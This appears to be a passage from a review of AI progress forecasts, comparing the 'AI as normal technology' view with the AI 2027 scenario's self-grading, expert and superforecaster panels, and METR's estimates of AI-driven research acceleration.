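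In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capabilities, which they expect to keep improving quickly. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to make these trials faster. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

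This position doesn't contradict Hassabis's or Legg's dates, since a system could meet either definition of AGI long before most organisations had adapted to it. It does contradict forecasts that compress a century of progress into a few years, as well as the growth forecast implied by Anthropic employees' answers. IT之家 reports that the median employee's answers imply economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the public and actual growth of 2.2% in the United States last year. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that a disaster with mass deaths or the overthrow of the government will happen within six months. Slow adoption offers little protection against that, because an attack doesn't require the cooperation of the institutions it harms.

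The disagreement with the AI Futures Project is partly empirical. An AI company can change its own research faster than a hospital can change its trials, so organisational delay is a weak argument against a Superhuman AI Researcher. Kapoor and colleagues make a better argument. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. These results are evidence against automated research in 2026, but later models may do better, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests.

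### The track record

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, though they consider that a worse indicator. At 65%, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. A preliminary update in July raised the overall pace to about 75%, which moves the transition to roughly August 2027 to November 2028.

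By November, the same group calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be true if AI at a given level of ability helps research more than the scenario assumed. Otherwise, METR's estimate is too high. Naam says that the tasks in *AI 2027* are far longer than those OpenAI's agents reliably complete in real work, and that the gap has grown. Longterm Wiki notes that *AI 2027* never presented AGI in 2027 as a confident prediction, so missing that date would not by itself refute it.

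Panels have more often underestimated the pace of progress. Murphy and colleagues reported in 2025 that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, or about 6% a year if the chance were the same every year. AI proved one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Mother Jones reports that an Anthropic mathematician announced the proof, which was made with Claude. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year, with medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, reached about four hours, by Naam's figure.

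Forecasters who follow AI research closely also expected less acceleration than METR reported. Mowshowitz writes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15-fold to 1.3-fold this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Greenblatt's range may still prove right, since it includes the low end of METR's estimate, 1.24-fold.

In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), 8 experts and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they assumed that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. Both groups thought that post-training was the most likely source of a speedup and that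 a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely.

That question is still open, but a threefold pace no longer looks far off. The ECI has risen about twice as fast since early 2024 as before, and METR's estimate for all developers adds a factor of 1.4 since October 2025. Multiplying the two gives 2.8. The comparison is rough because the two periods overlap, the early ECI record is thin, and the index may not rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute. The faster pace would also have to last for two years.

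These results are more informative about the next year or two than about superintelligence, on which no forecaster has a scored record. Forecasters with a good record on time horizons or mathematics have shown skill at judging how fast measured abilities grow, but they may not know how much ability full automation of research requires, or whether progress will keep accelerating afterwards. Forecasters also don't revise their dates consistently in one direction. According to FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026.

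The 2025 study shows that even an accurate forecast of acceleration would leave much disagreement. Experts gave each of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year, a median chance above 18%, while superforecasters put each below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed that AI progress had accelerated threefold, or even tenfold, but the gap between the groups did not close.
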